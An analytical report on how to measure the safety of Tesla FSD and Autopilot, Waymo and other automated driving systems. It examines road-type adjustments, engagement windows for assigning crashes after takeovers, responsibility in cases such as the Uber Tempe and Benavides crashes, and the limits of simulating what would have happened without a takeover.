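Tesla responds to the objection about easy miles by separating its figures by road class, which it calls a "meaningful proxy" for how complex the driving is. This response has some force, because the advantage survives the adjustment, with a standardized ratio of 0.52. Tesla also argues that FSD's safety shouldn't depend on how well the software drives by itself, because driver monitoring and the driver's ability to take over are part of the design. Its claim is therefore about the team rate. That is a fair answer to the complaint that drivers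 rescue the system, but it doesn't address easy miles, because a car and driver who stay on easier roads will crash less often even if the software contributes nothing.

Koopman concludes that a fair comparison might or might not show FSD to be more dangerous than manual driving, which was reasonable for the November report. Given the dashboard's data, it is less likely that switching on FSD causes harm, because drivers' preference for using it in easier conditions within each road class would have to be strong enough to hide that harm. The size of any benefit remains uncertain.

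### Goodall's adjustment of Autopilot's record

The same dispute arose over Autopilot, Tesla's earlier system, which the company recommended mainly for freeways. From 2018, Tesla published quarterly miles-per-crash figures but did not give separate crash counts or mileage by road type. Noah Goodall had to get these numbers from other sources for *A Methodology for Normalizing Safety Statistics of Partially Automated Vehicles* (2021).

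He took road use from a study of 28 vehicles, 25 of them Teslas, driven mostly around Boston. In that study, 93 percent of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 miles per hour, which he treated as freeways, compared with 30 percent of manual miles. For relative crash risk, he used a study that recorded 3,500 American drivers in their own cars between 2012 and 2014. They had 2.01 times as many crashes per mile on other roads as on freeways, and did 28 percent of their driving on freeways.

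In the first quarter of 2021, Autopilot's reported rate was 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles. If *f* is its freeway rate and its rate on other roads is 2.01 times as high, then 0.93*f* + 0.07 × 2.01*f* = 23.9, so *f* is about 22.3. If 28 percent of Autopilot's miles had been on freeways and 72 percent on other roads, its overall rate would have been 38.6. The same adjustment raises the manual rate only from 48.8 to 49.5, because manual drivers already had about that mix. After the adjustment, Autopilot's crash rate is 22 percent lower than the manual rate, rather than 51 percent lower.

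Adjusting for road type cuts Autopilot's average advantage over the 11 quarters Goodall analyzed from 43 percent to 10 percent. In two quarters, Autopilot's adjusted rate was higher than the manual one. Road type therefore explains most of Autopilot's apparent benefit but about a fifth of FSD's, partly because people use FSD on a wider range of roads.

Goodall's result depends heavily on the borrowed figure of 2.01. In the 2025 dashboard, manually driven Teslas had about 3.5 times as many major collisions per mile on other roads as on highways. If that ratio had applied in early 2021, Autopilot's adjusted rate would have been about 57, worse than the manual rate of 50. But in the study of 3,500 drivers, airbag crashes were about as frequent on freeways as elsewhere, which would leave Autopilot's advantage almost intact, though that estimate rests on only about nine crashes. Tesla could have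 settled the matter by publishing its crashes by road type, as it later did for FSD.

Goodall also adjusted for age. In a survey of Tesla owners, fewer than 1 percent were aged 16 to 24, compared with 12 percent of licensed drivers, and that age group had nearly three times as many crashes per mile as drivers aged 40 to 54. Correcting for this raised the estimated crash rates by about 10 percent. The correction matters when comparing Teslas with the national average, but it makes little difference when comparing Autopilot with manual driving, because he had to assume the same mix of ages for both.

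### The 40 percent claim for Autosteer

The US regulator, NHTSA, made an even earlier claim. After a fatal crash in 2016, it investigated Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, and reported in 2017 that crashes in which airbags deployed had fallen by 40 percent after Autosteer was installed. Quality Control Systems, a private company that analyzes safety data, sued to obtain the figures and won after almost two years. Hackaday, a technology news site, described what the company found.

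NHTSA compared cars before and after they received Autosteer, counting all their miles whether or not the driver used it. This avoids selection by use, because if owners save Autosteer for easy roads, the harder miles they drive themselves still count. But the comparison requires knowing each car's mileage when Autosteer was installed, and for 53 percent of the cars there was a gap between the last odometer reading without it and the first reading with it. NHTSA treated the earlier reading as the mileage at installation, which favored Autosteer.

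Only 13 percent of the cars had matching readings. Those cars had 32 airbag crashes in 42 million miles before Autosteer and 64 in 52 million miles afterwards, an increase of about 60 percent in crashes per mile. Adding the cars that came with Autosteer from the factory reduced the increase to 37 percent. These numbers don't establish that Autosteer was dangerous either, because there were so few crashes that the 95 percent interval around the 60 percent increase runs from about 6 percent to 147 percent, and the cars with matching readings may not have been typical. NHTSA later withdrew its claim.

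### Insurance claims and other independent evidence

Researchers can take the same approach with insurance data, where the records are better. An insurer knows how many claims each car produces in a year, including claims from when the owner was driving by hand. If partial automation prevents many crashes, cars that have it should produce fewer claims than otherwise similar cars, even if their owners use it only on easy roads. But the effect will look small if people seldom switch the system on, and buyers who choose it may still differ from those who don't.

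Evidence from other sources is less favorable than Tesla's. Koopman cites IIHS insurance data in which Tesla's injury and medical claims are unimpressive, and reports the institute's conclusion that systems like FSD are for convenience, not safety. ETSC's April 2026 letter, *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, similarly cites a lack of evidence that assisted driving adds any safety benefit beyond mandatory features such as automatic emergency braking. A lack of evidence doesn't prove there is no benefit, and insurance claims for whole Tesla models can't isolate the effect of FSD. But a benefit as large as Tesla's figures imply should eventually show up in those claims if owners use FSD for much of their driving.

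Other independent checks address different questions. Euro NCAP's *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* (2025) didn't measure crash rates. It graded how well systems balance keeping the driver involved with providing a safety backup, and concluded that Tesla and Volvo could do better. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reports that the Dutch authority ran its own tests and validated how Tesla collected its data. This makes errors in the counts less likely, but accurate counts can still come from easier driving. ETSC's spokesman, quoted in Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026), wanted Tesla to give its data to a university for verification. That would help most if the data included the weather, time and traffic for each trip.

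### The European test fleet

The overview of Tesla's dashboard also reports more than 793,000 miles of FSD testing in eight European countries without a major or minor collision "due to FSD (Supervised) performance". A later section puts the total at 993,940 miles. Trained Tesla employees drove the cars and could take over at any time.

Driving 793,000 miles without a collision is not enough to show that FSD is safer than manual driving. European customers who drive newer Teslas manually have about 1.2 major and minor collisions per million miles. At that rate, 793,000 miles would produce 0.9 collisions on average, with about a 40 percent chance of none. The chance of no major collisions would be about 80 percent. When there are no collisions, the upper end of the 95 percent range for the collision rate is roughly three divided by the distance. Here that is 3.8 per million miles, about three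 times the manual customers' rate.

Tesla's operators also had no collisions in the 1.95 million miles they drove manually while collecting training data in Europe. That was twice the distance driven with FSD, so the clean FSD record may owe as much to the trained drivers as to the software. Even a much longer record of this kind would measure the team rate with professional supervisors.

Tesla's tests on fixed routes are more informative about the effect of selective use, because the company chose the roads in advance and drivers couldn't save FSD for the easy parts. Employees completed 611 runs through difficult parts of six European cities, some in rain or at night. Tesla divided the runs into about 233,000 encounters with features such as junctions and crosswalks, and counted an encounter as a failure if the driver had to take over to keep the driving safe or legal.

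FSD passed 99 percent of these encounters, and Tesla classed none of the failures as safety-critical. But the 2,267 failures amount to about one for every 10 kilometers of driving. Some takeovers may have counted as more than one failure, for example at a junction with traffic lights, and many involved bus lanes or stop signs where a mistake might have harmed nobody. In the other takeovers, the employee may have prevented a crash.

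## Who is blamed when harm follows a takeover?

When a takeover fails to prevent a crash, someone has to decide whether the crash belongs in the AI's record or the driver's. Assigning it to whoever had control at impact tends to favor the AI. An engagement window corrects for this by counting a crash as involving the AI if the AI was active within a set period before it. The length of that period can change an AI's crash rate severalfold.

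### How the window changes the count

Suppose a fleet has ten crashes, at 0, 0, 1, 2, 4, 6, 9, 14, 25 and 50 seconds after disengagement, where 0 means that the system was on until impact. If only crashes with the system on until impact count as the AI's, it has two. If crashes within five seconds of disengagement also count, it has five, and if the limit is thirty seconds, the period that US crash-reporting rules use, it has nine. The same ten crashes therefore give the AI a crash rate 4.5 times as high under the thirty-second rule as under the first.

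A longer window has its own error, because some drivers who switch off the automation will have an ordinary crash in the next half minute that has nothing to do with the AI. Suppose the fleet had 10 million disengagements, and each time the driver carried on by hand for at least a minute at about 30 miles per hour. If these drivers normally have one crash per million miles, that is one per 120 million seconds at this speed. The first thirty seconds after every disengagement add up to 300 million seconds, so we would expect 2.5 ordinary crashes in that time.

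| Time since disengagement | Crashes | Ordinary crashes expected | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 seconds | 3 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 10 to 30 seconds | 2 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| 30 to 60 seconds | 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 |

The table leaves out the two crashes in which the system was still on. Among the other eight, the excess nearly disappears after ten seconds. A five-second window would miss two crashes that were probably related to the handoff, while a thirty-second window would add two that chance could easily explain. With so few crashes, this is only an illustration, but a company with thousands could plot the excess by time since disengagement and see where it ends, instead of picking a window in advance.

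The crash rate after takeovers has to be compared with the rate in similar driving. Drivers often switch the system off to leave a highway, so if their crashes are compared with those in highway driving, the extra crashes on ramps and town streets will look like an effect of the handoff. Even a higher rate than in similar driving doesn't prove that the AI did anything wrong. If a truck swerves into the lane and the driver takes over and hits it, the truck caused the crash, even though it came right after a disengagement.

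### Tesla's five-second rule

Tesla uses a five-second engagement window for FSD, as it did for Autopilot. In 2021 it said the rule was meant to keep its statistics "conservative", according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Vehicle Safety Report Q2 2021*. On its European dashboard, Tesla also justifies the window by noting that drivers need time to recognize a hazard and take control, and that the system sometimes aborts by itself shortly before impact.

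Koopman objects that drivers can take much longer than five seconds to respond to an unexpected danger. He thinks Tesla deliberately chose five seconds over the regulator's thirty, and expects that a longer window would reveal more crashes that FSD may have contributed to. A longer window can only add crashes to FSD's count, but nobody outside Tesla can work out how many it would add, or how many of those would be ordinary crashes, without the time of disengagement for each one. Koopman also complains that Tesla redacts data that other companies leave in their public crash reports.

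Both sides argue from reaction time, but how it matters depends on who starts the handoff. If the driver starts it, they notice the hazard while the system is still on. The window then has to cover only the time afterward, when the driver may still be working out the traffic situation or dealing with a position the AI steered into. If the system switches itself off, the driver may not begin to react until that moment, so the window has to cover the reaction as well. A five-second window is therefore easier to defend for takeovers that drivers start.

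### How long drivers need to recover

Experiments, mostly in driving simulators, have measured both delays. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang, De Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies and found that drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to take over. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers to resume control when there was no emergency, and the drivers took from about 2 to about 26 seconds.

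Drivers can have their hands on the wheel before they understand the traffic around them. For *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (2017), Lu, Coster and De Winter showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, then asked them to reconstruct where the other cars were and how fast they were going. Their memory of the positions improved with viewing time up to about 7 to 12 seconds, while their judgments of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds after the automation switched off before they held a steady position in the lane.

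Five seconds is enough for a typical driver to take the wheel, but not to regain full awareness of the road. A window of ten or fifteen seconds would cover most of the recovery in drivers' awareness of positions on the road, and thirty seconds would also allow for slow responders. The steering result doesn't justify a forty-second window, because a car can drift slightly within its lane with little danger of a crash. The experiments also tended to let drivers look away from the road, which Level 2 drivers aren't supposed to do, although many do.

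Crash data suggest a shorter period. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes 55 crashes in which drivers seemed to have switched off Autopilot's steering by accident, by turning the wheel too hard, while the cruise control stayed on. In 43 of them, the crash came less than five seconds later. A five-second window would include those 43 and might miss the other 12. But the sample probably contains too few late crashes, because NHTSA started from crashes in which someone alleged that Autopilot was in use, and people are less likely to allege that when the system went off half a minute earlier.

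### Crashes within seconds of switching off

In the best-known cases, the crash came well under five seconds after the AI stopped driving. In October 2021, a test car from the robotaxi company Pony.ai hit a center divider and a traffic sign in Fremont, California. The crash came within 2.5 seconds of the driving system shutting down, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The system turned itself off because a diagnostic check had wrongly flagged a harmless rounding difference as an error in the car's location. Nobody was in the driver's seat. A rule that counts only crashes where the AI was on at impact would leave this one out of the AI's record, even though there was no human driver to blame. The state withdrew the company's permit, and Pony.ai corrected the code and recalled three vehicles.

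In 2022, NHTSA reported that in 16 crashes in which Teslas hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles, Autopilot had given up control less than one second before impact on average. This doesn't show that Tesla designed the system to switch off to escape blame, as some commentators suspected, and Tesla's published statistics would count such crashes under Autopilot anyway. Late braking is a simpler explanation for many late disengagements, since braking switches Autopilot off. In 82 percent of 135 incidents in NHTSA's later review, drivers braked less than a second before the crash or not at all.

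The Xiaomi crash of March 2025 shows how little a driver may be able to do after a takeover. A Xiaomi SU7 was driving itself at about 72 miles per hour on an expressway in Anhui, China, where roadworks had closed a lane. According to Xiaomi's published timeline, the system warned of an obstacle and began to slow down, and the driver took over about a second later. The car hit a concrete barrier between one and three seconds after that, at about 60 miles per hour, and three people died. Unless a safety record also attributes crashes to the system for some period after a takeover, it would count this one as a crash under manual driving.

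The driver reacted faster than the average in the takeover experiments. At 72 miles per hour a car covers about 32 meters a second, and a hard stop takes around 65 meters once the brakes are fully on, so the driver had almost no time to hesitate. An attentive driver might have noticed the roadworks before the warning came, and Xiaomi's timeline also includes an alert to hold the wheel about eight minutes earlier. Even so, it would be odd to treat the last few seconds as typical human driving.

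### Active, contributing or at fault

An engagement window shows only whether the AI was active close to the crash. People often confuse this with whether the AI contributed to the crash or who is legally at fault. The AI can be active without contributing, as when another driver hits the AI's car while it waits at a red light. It can also contribute to a crash that happens after it has switched off, as it did at Pony.ai. A human can be legally at fault for a crash that better software would have prevented.

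All three judgments differed after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, according to the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator. Technically, that switched the system off, so a log that recorded only the state at impact would show a human driver.

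The software clearly contributed to the crash. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but it kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking for times when Uber's software was driving. The NTSB nevertheless gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticized Uber for poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its safety drivers.

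A prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Anyone who classified the crash by its criminal outcome would record it as human error and leave the software failure out of the system's safety record.

The parties in the Benavides case disagreed even about whether the AI was active. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. According to *Benavides v. Tesla*, a report on the site CarComplaints, Tesla argued that Autopilot had nothing to do with the crash because McGee was pressing the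 accelerator, which overrode the system.

Autopilot combines steering with speed control, and a driver can override one without the other. In the 55 crashes that NHTSA described, drivers had cancelled the steering while the speed control stayed on. Pressing the accelerator overrides the speed control but leaves the steering on. A yes-or-no entry for "active" can't describe a crash well after a partial override like these, so a useful log would record each function separately.

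The evidence about which systems were active also comes largely from the manufacturer. Koopman notes that Tesla claimed in this case not to have a crash report that the car had sent. NHTSA found other crashes with Autopilot engaged that Tesla's automatic reporting had missed. A longer engagement window would not capture crashes the company doesn't know about.

According to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, the plaintiffs based their causation argument on three features the car lacked: a limit on where drivers could use Autopilot, a camera to check that they were paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The Chamber replies that these features weren't standard in 2019, that no car then on sale would have prevented the crash, and that braking for hazards outside the lane would have caused false alarms.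 Florida law judges a product by the state of the art when it was made, so this is a serious argument about legal liability. It is weaker on causation, because a missing feature can contribute to a crash even if every competitor's car lacks it too.

In August 2025, a jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed, and in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce still listed the appeal as pending that summer.

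The jury's 33 percent is a share of legal responsibility, so counting it as a third of a crash in Autopilot's record would be a mistake. Unlike causal contributions, legal shares must add up to 100 percent. If the crash required both an inattentive driver and a system that let him stay inattentive, removing either would have prevented the whole crash. A successful appeal wouldn't show that Autopilot played no part either, since the court could reverse the verdict over how Florida law treats product design.

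Tesla won a trial in California in 2023 after arguing that the driver had been drinking and that there was no evidence he had switched Autopilot on (Fortune, 2023). If Autopilot was off throughout, the crash is not evidence of how well it drives.

### The moral crumple zone

Blame often ends up with the driver. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human in an automated system can similarly absorb blame, which protects the technology's reputation. The blame falls on the nearest operator, even when that person had limited control and designers and managers had made the mistake likely.

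One of Elish's main examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. American headlines focused on the pilots' confusion. Elish points out that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, and that pilots lose practice when automation does most of the flying. Under the certification rules she describes, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take control, so any failure after that counts as the pilot's.

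The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. A five-second or thirty-second window would not link the crash to the autopilot, even though the handoff was central to it. A window that suits cars, where most dangers develop within seconds, may be far too short for other kinds of automation.

Elish acknowledges that operators don't always take the blame. She discusses the Therac-25, a 1980s radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses. Newspapers and investigators blamed the computer. She suggests this was because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry and because the operators had no way to know that anything was wrong. Her argument concerns public perceptions of blame more than legal liability.

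It fits the Tempe crash quite well. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The NTSB's preliminary report on the software came two months later. It fits Benavides less well. Tesla blamed "a distracted driver" (Fortune, 2025), but the jury still assigned a third of the responsibility to the company. The verdict came more than six years after the crash, and lawyers had spent much of that time examining Autopilot's design. The case is closer to what happened with the Therac-25.

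Although Vasquez and McGee can be called crumple zones, both were negligent. Vasquez was looking at her phone when her job was to watch the road, and McGee was reaching for his at 62 miles per hour. Devitt (2022), writing about military AI, offers a test that separates such cases from Elish's clearer ones. Under this test, people are to blame for a harm only if they understood the situation, were able to intervene and were free to do so. Ignorance is no excuse if they brought it on themselves.

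By this test, Vasquez and McGee deserve blame, because each would have seen the danger by looking up. The Xiaomi driver had much less opportunity to intervene after the warning. The drivers who switched off Autopilot's steering without noticing poorly understood their situation, and NHTSA attributed those crashes to a combination of inattention and the system's design. Autopilot resisted manual steering and stopped steering if the driver pushed harder, whereas the other companies' systems that NHTSA tested resumed steering automatically after the driver's input.

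Driver negligence is also partly predictable. NHTSA could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the crashes in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit something in its path. An attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to see the hazard in 59 of them, and at least ten seconds in 19 of those 59. Those drivers should have been watching, but NHTSA also concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep them watching and that Tesla was an outlier among its competitors in this respect. If a design regularly leads drivers to stop paying attention, the resulting crashes belong in the system's safety record, even when a court would be right to hold each driver responsible.

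## Can simulation show what would have happened without the takeover?

Counterfactual simulation reconstructs what the AI would have done if the driver had left it on, which lets researchers estimate how many crashes the driver prevented. The simulation is most believable for the few seconds after a takeover, and even then the result depends on how it models other road users' reactions.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) was the first detailed public example. It is dated, because it describes Waymo's 2019 software and the company's cars have since traveled nearly 200 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo (2026). But it remains useful because it reports every contact, real or simulated. It covers 6.1 million miles around Phoenix with trained operators at the wheel and 65,000 miles without a driver.

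### Waymo's method

Waymo restarted its driving software in simulation from the moment of disengagement, using the car's recorded position, speed, acceleration and sensor data. It ran the version that was on the car at the time. A newer version would have been misleading, because engineers had already used the 2019 disengagements to improve it.

The simulator worked out where the car would have gone over the next few seconds and checked whether its path overlapped with anyone else's recorded path. If the paths didn't overlap, Waymo counted no contact.

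An overlap between vehicles in the simulation did not automatically count as a collision. For example, a Waymo car might start to slow for a pedestrian who does not intend to cross, and the operator might take over and keep going, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. In the simulation without the takeover, the Waymo car slows down and the recorded car behind drives straight through it, although a real driver would probably have braked.

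For overlaps, Waymo therefore replaced the recorded path with a model of how the other person would have tried to avoid a collision, by braking or swerving after a response time and within the limits of human ability. Waymo calibrated these models on real crashes and near-crashes, and used separate models for different kinds of road users, such as truck drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. If the car and the other person still collided in the simulation, Waymo estimated the severity from the speed and angle of impact and from what the car had hit.

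### What the simulations added

Waymo's cars had 20 real contacts, including one with no operator in the car. Simulation produced another 27, after disengagements in which the operator had avoided contact. Two of the 20 real contacts came after a disengagement and would have been worse without it, so Waymo counted them as simulated. Its published totals are therefore 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts, but the team rate has to include all 20 real ones.

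Eight of the 47 contacts, three real and five simulated, were severe enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle.

| | Real contacts | Real and simulated contacts | Real contacts per million miles | Real and simulated contacts per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All contacts | 20 | 47 | 3.2 | 7.6 |
| Airbag-level contacts | 3 | 8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |

Including the simulated events multiplies the overall contact rate by about 2.4 and the rate of airbag-level contacts by about 2.7. If no takeover caused any of the real contacts, the higher rates estimate how often the cars would have made contact driving alone. Even if every simulation was right, with only eight airbag-level events, the 95 percent interval for their rate runs from about 0.6 to 2.6 per million miles. Waymo expected none of the 47 events to cause severe injuries and acknowledged that 6.1 million miles were too few to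 estimate how often such injuries would occur.

The simulation found a contact in 27 disengagements, which were less than 0.1 percent of the total. There must therefore have been more than 27,000 disengagements, or at least one every 230 miles. Waymo counted every disengagement, whatever the reason. Treating each one as a prevented collision would overestimate the number prevented about a thousandfold, but ignoring them all would miss more than half of the contacts, actual and simulated, because the simulated ones outnumbered the actual ones.

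The simulated collisions also differed in type from the actual ones. In 14 of the 18 contacts that Waymo classed as actual, another vehicle rear-ended its car. Sideswipes and angled collisions, which typically happen at junctions, made up only 2 of the 18 actual contacts but 23 of the 29 simulated ones. An operator stopped at a red light can do little about a driver behind who fails to stop, but can often brake for a car that pulls out ahead.

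In four of the simulated collisions, the Waymo car was slowing for a right turn with its signal on when another driver tried to pass it on the right. The operator took over each time, but in simulation the software made the turn and the cars collided, a problem that a count of real crashes would not reveal.

Waymo points out that other people had broken road rules or driven badly in all eight of the most severe events. Its operators still avoided five of them. Waymo chose operators with good driving records, trained them in defensive driving and gave them nothing to do but watch, so an ordinary driver might not have avoided the same five.

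### What the method can miss

Waymo calls its simulations "informative, but not definitive". Some simulated collisions might not have happened in reality, and some disengagements that looked harmless might have ended in a collision if another driver had been distracted.

The models of human reaction don't capture variation in how people respond, because they always produce the same response to the same situation. Suppose that in each of 100 cases, without the takeover, another driver would have had 1.5 seconds to start braking to avoid a collision. If the modeled driver always brakes after 1.2 seconds, the simulation shows no collisions. But if one in ten real drivers needs longer than 1.5 seconds, there would have been about ten. Waymo used single responses for simplicity and suggested that future work could give each outcome a probability.

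The difference could be large because there were so many disengagements. If the ones with no simulated contact really had a 1 in 1,000 chance of contact on average, they would add about 27 contacts and roughly double the simulated total. The true average may be much lower, since many disengagements were routine, but the published results can't rule out 1 in 1,000.

Waymo also modeled people's reactions only where the simulated car's path overlapped with their recorded paths. For example, an operator might take over and speed up, so a driver waiting at a side street decides not to pull out. If the Waymo car had continued slowly, that driver might have pulled out in front of it. But because the driver waits in the recording, the paths don't overlap and Waymo counts no contact.

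The simulation's starting point can also be slightly wrong. Wang and Zhou studied takeovers in consumer cars and found that, in 65.6 percent of those that involved braking or steering, the driver began to do so before the system disengaged. A simulation that starts at disengagement may therefore begin with a car that the driver is already slowing down. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds, so this would usually make little difference.

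A simulation of a few seconds also reveals little about slower failures, such as a car that blocks a road. Waymo counted only contact, so it left out failures such as running a red light at an empty intersection or forcing a cyclist to swerve. It didn't simulate what happened after the first impact, though it reports that later impacts are rarely worse than the first.

Nobody outside Waymo can repeat the work, because the company controls the software, the recordings and the reaction models. It published diagrams of the eight most severe events, so readers can judge whether those simulated outcomes are plausible. They can't check the thousands of disengagements in which Waymo found no contact, where a mistake would matter more.

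### Which takeovers were necessary?

A company could use simulation to decide which takeovers to report. Koopman warns about a rule that counts a takeover only if the simulated car hits something. Such a rule reasonably leaves out a takeover when the car would have passed a pedestrian with ten feet to spare, but it also leaves out one when the car would have missed by an inch. Waymo's study avoids part of this problem by stating the total share of disengagements without contact, but it doesn't show how many of those were near misses.

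Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026), in *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests*, used a broader definition of necessity. They drove a Volkswagen van with Autoware, an open-source driving system, for 236 kilometers on city streets, country roads and a highway near Munich. There were 30 takeovers, not counting planned ones. An expert reviewed the recordings and put each takeover into one of five categories:

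| Category | What would probably have happened without the takeover |
|---|---|
| Critical safety failure | A collision, a road departure or another serious hazard |
| Precautionary | The system was misbehaving but would have recovered |
| Regulatory violation | The van would have broken a traffic rule without immediate danger |
| Operational deadlock | The van would have stayed safely stuck |
| False positive | The van would have continued safely and legally |

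Six of the 30 takeovers were false positives. In five of these, the van was approaching an object it had already detected, and the driver probably didn't trust the van to respond. With so few takeovers, the 95 percent interval for the share of false positives runs from about 8 to 39 percent.

A rule that counted only simulated collisions would also exclude many of the other takeovers. In three of them, the van misread a red light as green or off, and in six it got stuck behind vehicles parked in its lane. But eight takeovers happened after the system lost track of an object, and in one of these the van accelerated towards a bus that was still in front of it.

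Seegert and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are subjective and that they didn't use the safety drivers' own explanations. Even simpler labels can be unreliable. When Wang and Zhou had 325 clips relabeled by driving situation, the new labels matched the old ones 79.4 percent of the time. To reduce bias toward either of two control methods, *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) hid from its rater which one was in use. The rater blamed outdated steering commands for one of seven takeovers, planning errors for four and outside causes for two. Even a blinded rater, though, has to guess what would have happened without the takeover.

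Drivers may also take over because a car brakes later than they would, even if it would have stopped in time. Wang and Zhou fitted a model of human braking to what drivers did after takeovers, then used it to simulate one second of human driving during the approach. Drivers were more likely to disengage the system when the car was closing the gap faster than the model predicted. This helps explain why people take over, but doesn't show whether they needed to.

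### Near-misses

Grading encounters by how close they came to a crash keeps near misses in the record. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) grades simulated encounters by their lowest time to collision. Zero is a crash, up to half a second is a near-crash, up to one second is high risk, and up to two seconds is risk. Another common measure is post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it.

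Near-misses are more common than crashes, but we can't work out how likely a crash is just by counting them. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes how researchers estimate this with extreme value theory, fitting a curve to the closest encounters and extending it to the point of collision. Suppose the lowest time to collision is under 2 seconds in 1,000 encounters, and that 100 of these are under 1.5 seconds and 10 are under 1 second. The number falls tenfold with each half second, so we would expect one encounter under 0.5 seconds and 0.1 collisions. If it fell only fivefold in each of the last two steps, we would expect 0.4 collisions. We can't tell from the observed encounters which is right.

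Takeovers add a further problem because drivers change how close an encounter gets. In Wang and Zhou's cases of rapid closing on a vehicle ahead, time to collision fell below two seconds after 40 percent of takeovers. Those times reflect the driver's braking, so a curve fitted to them estimates the crash rate of the AI and driver together. To estimate the AI's own rate, researchers would have to fit the curve to simulated encounters without the takeover, and the result would again depend on the simulator.

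### Newer simulators

A simulated car that leaves its recorded path needs camera images from places the real car never went. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator that generates those images by reconstructing the scene in three dimensions. The driving system UniAD scored 0.380 for detecting objects on real images, 0.265 on reconstructed images along the original path, and 0.242 on reconstructed images three meters to the side. A simulated failure may therefore come from poor images instead of poor driving, so AETHER marks when its images are no longer reliable.

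Li and colleagues also found that replaying recorded traffic produces too many collisions overall but too few caused by the tested car. This supports Waymo's decision to model reactions when paths overlap. It also suggests that using recorded traffic to find the overlaps could miss some collisions the AI would have caused.

Other new simulators are "world models", AI systems that generate video of what might happen next. In February 2026, Waymo introduced one that can replay a recorded drive along a different route. According to the company, the model stays realistic where reconstructions break down, although long simulations are harder to keep stable. The announcement doesn't include data on how accurately the model predicts the outcomes of takeovers.

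A realistic video can still leave out something that happened. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, give the example of a car that emerges from a side street just after the simulation starts. A world model that has only the earlier footage may generate an empty street. To test this, they ran the same scene twice in a conventional simulator with different driving, which gave them 186 cases with a known correct outcome.

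Zhang and colleagues scored each prediction from 0, if it resembled a scene without the event, to 1, if it matched the correct scene. Two existing world models averaged 0.38 and 0.31. When they also gave the models footage of what had happened next, the scores rose to 0.70 and 0.67. Each prediction covered only one second, and the other vehicles followed fixed scripts, so the test did not require predicting how people would react.

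Takeovers can also bias the simulator's training data. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that drivers and safety operators resolve most conflicts before they become collisions, so recordings of dangerous situations nearly always end safely. The researchers gave two world models footage from half a second before 100 real crashes. One model generated a collision in only 9 percent of cases and the other in only 12 percent. In some of the other videos, the car about to be hit vanished or sped away. A simulator with this bias would make most takeovers look unnecessary.

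A model that the researchers trained partly on crash footage generated a collision in 86 percent of the same cases, but also in 8 percent of safe clips from the same collection and up to 1 percent of clips from an ordinary driving dataset. Those error rates are too high for counting rare collisions. A model that was wrong about 1 percent of 27,000 harmless disengagements would add 270 false collisions, ten times the number of collisions that Waymo's simulations found.

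### Checking a simulator against reality

Companies have begun to compare simulated results with real tests. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that six versions of Xiaomi's driving software ranked the same in simulation as in real vehicles for dangerous lane changes and late braking. The absolute correlations were 0.88 and 0.84. With only six versions, the 95 percent interval for the 0.84 correlation runs from about 0.1 to 0.98. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that the simulated failure rates are accurate, because a simulator that produced half the real number of failures for every version would still rank them correctly.

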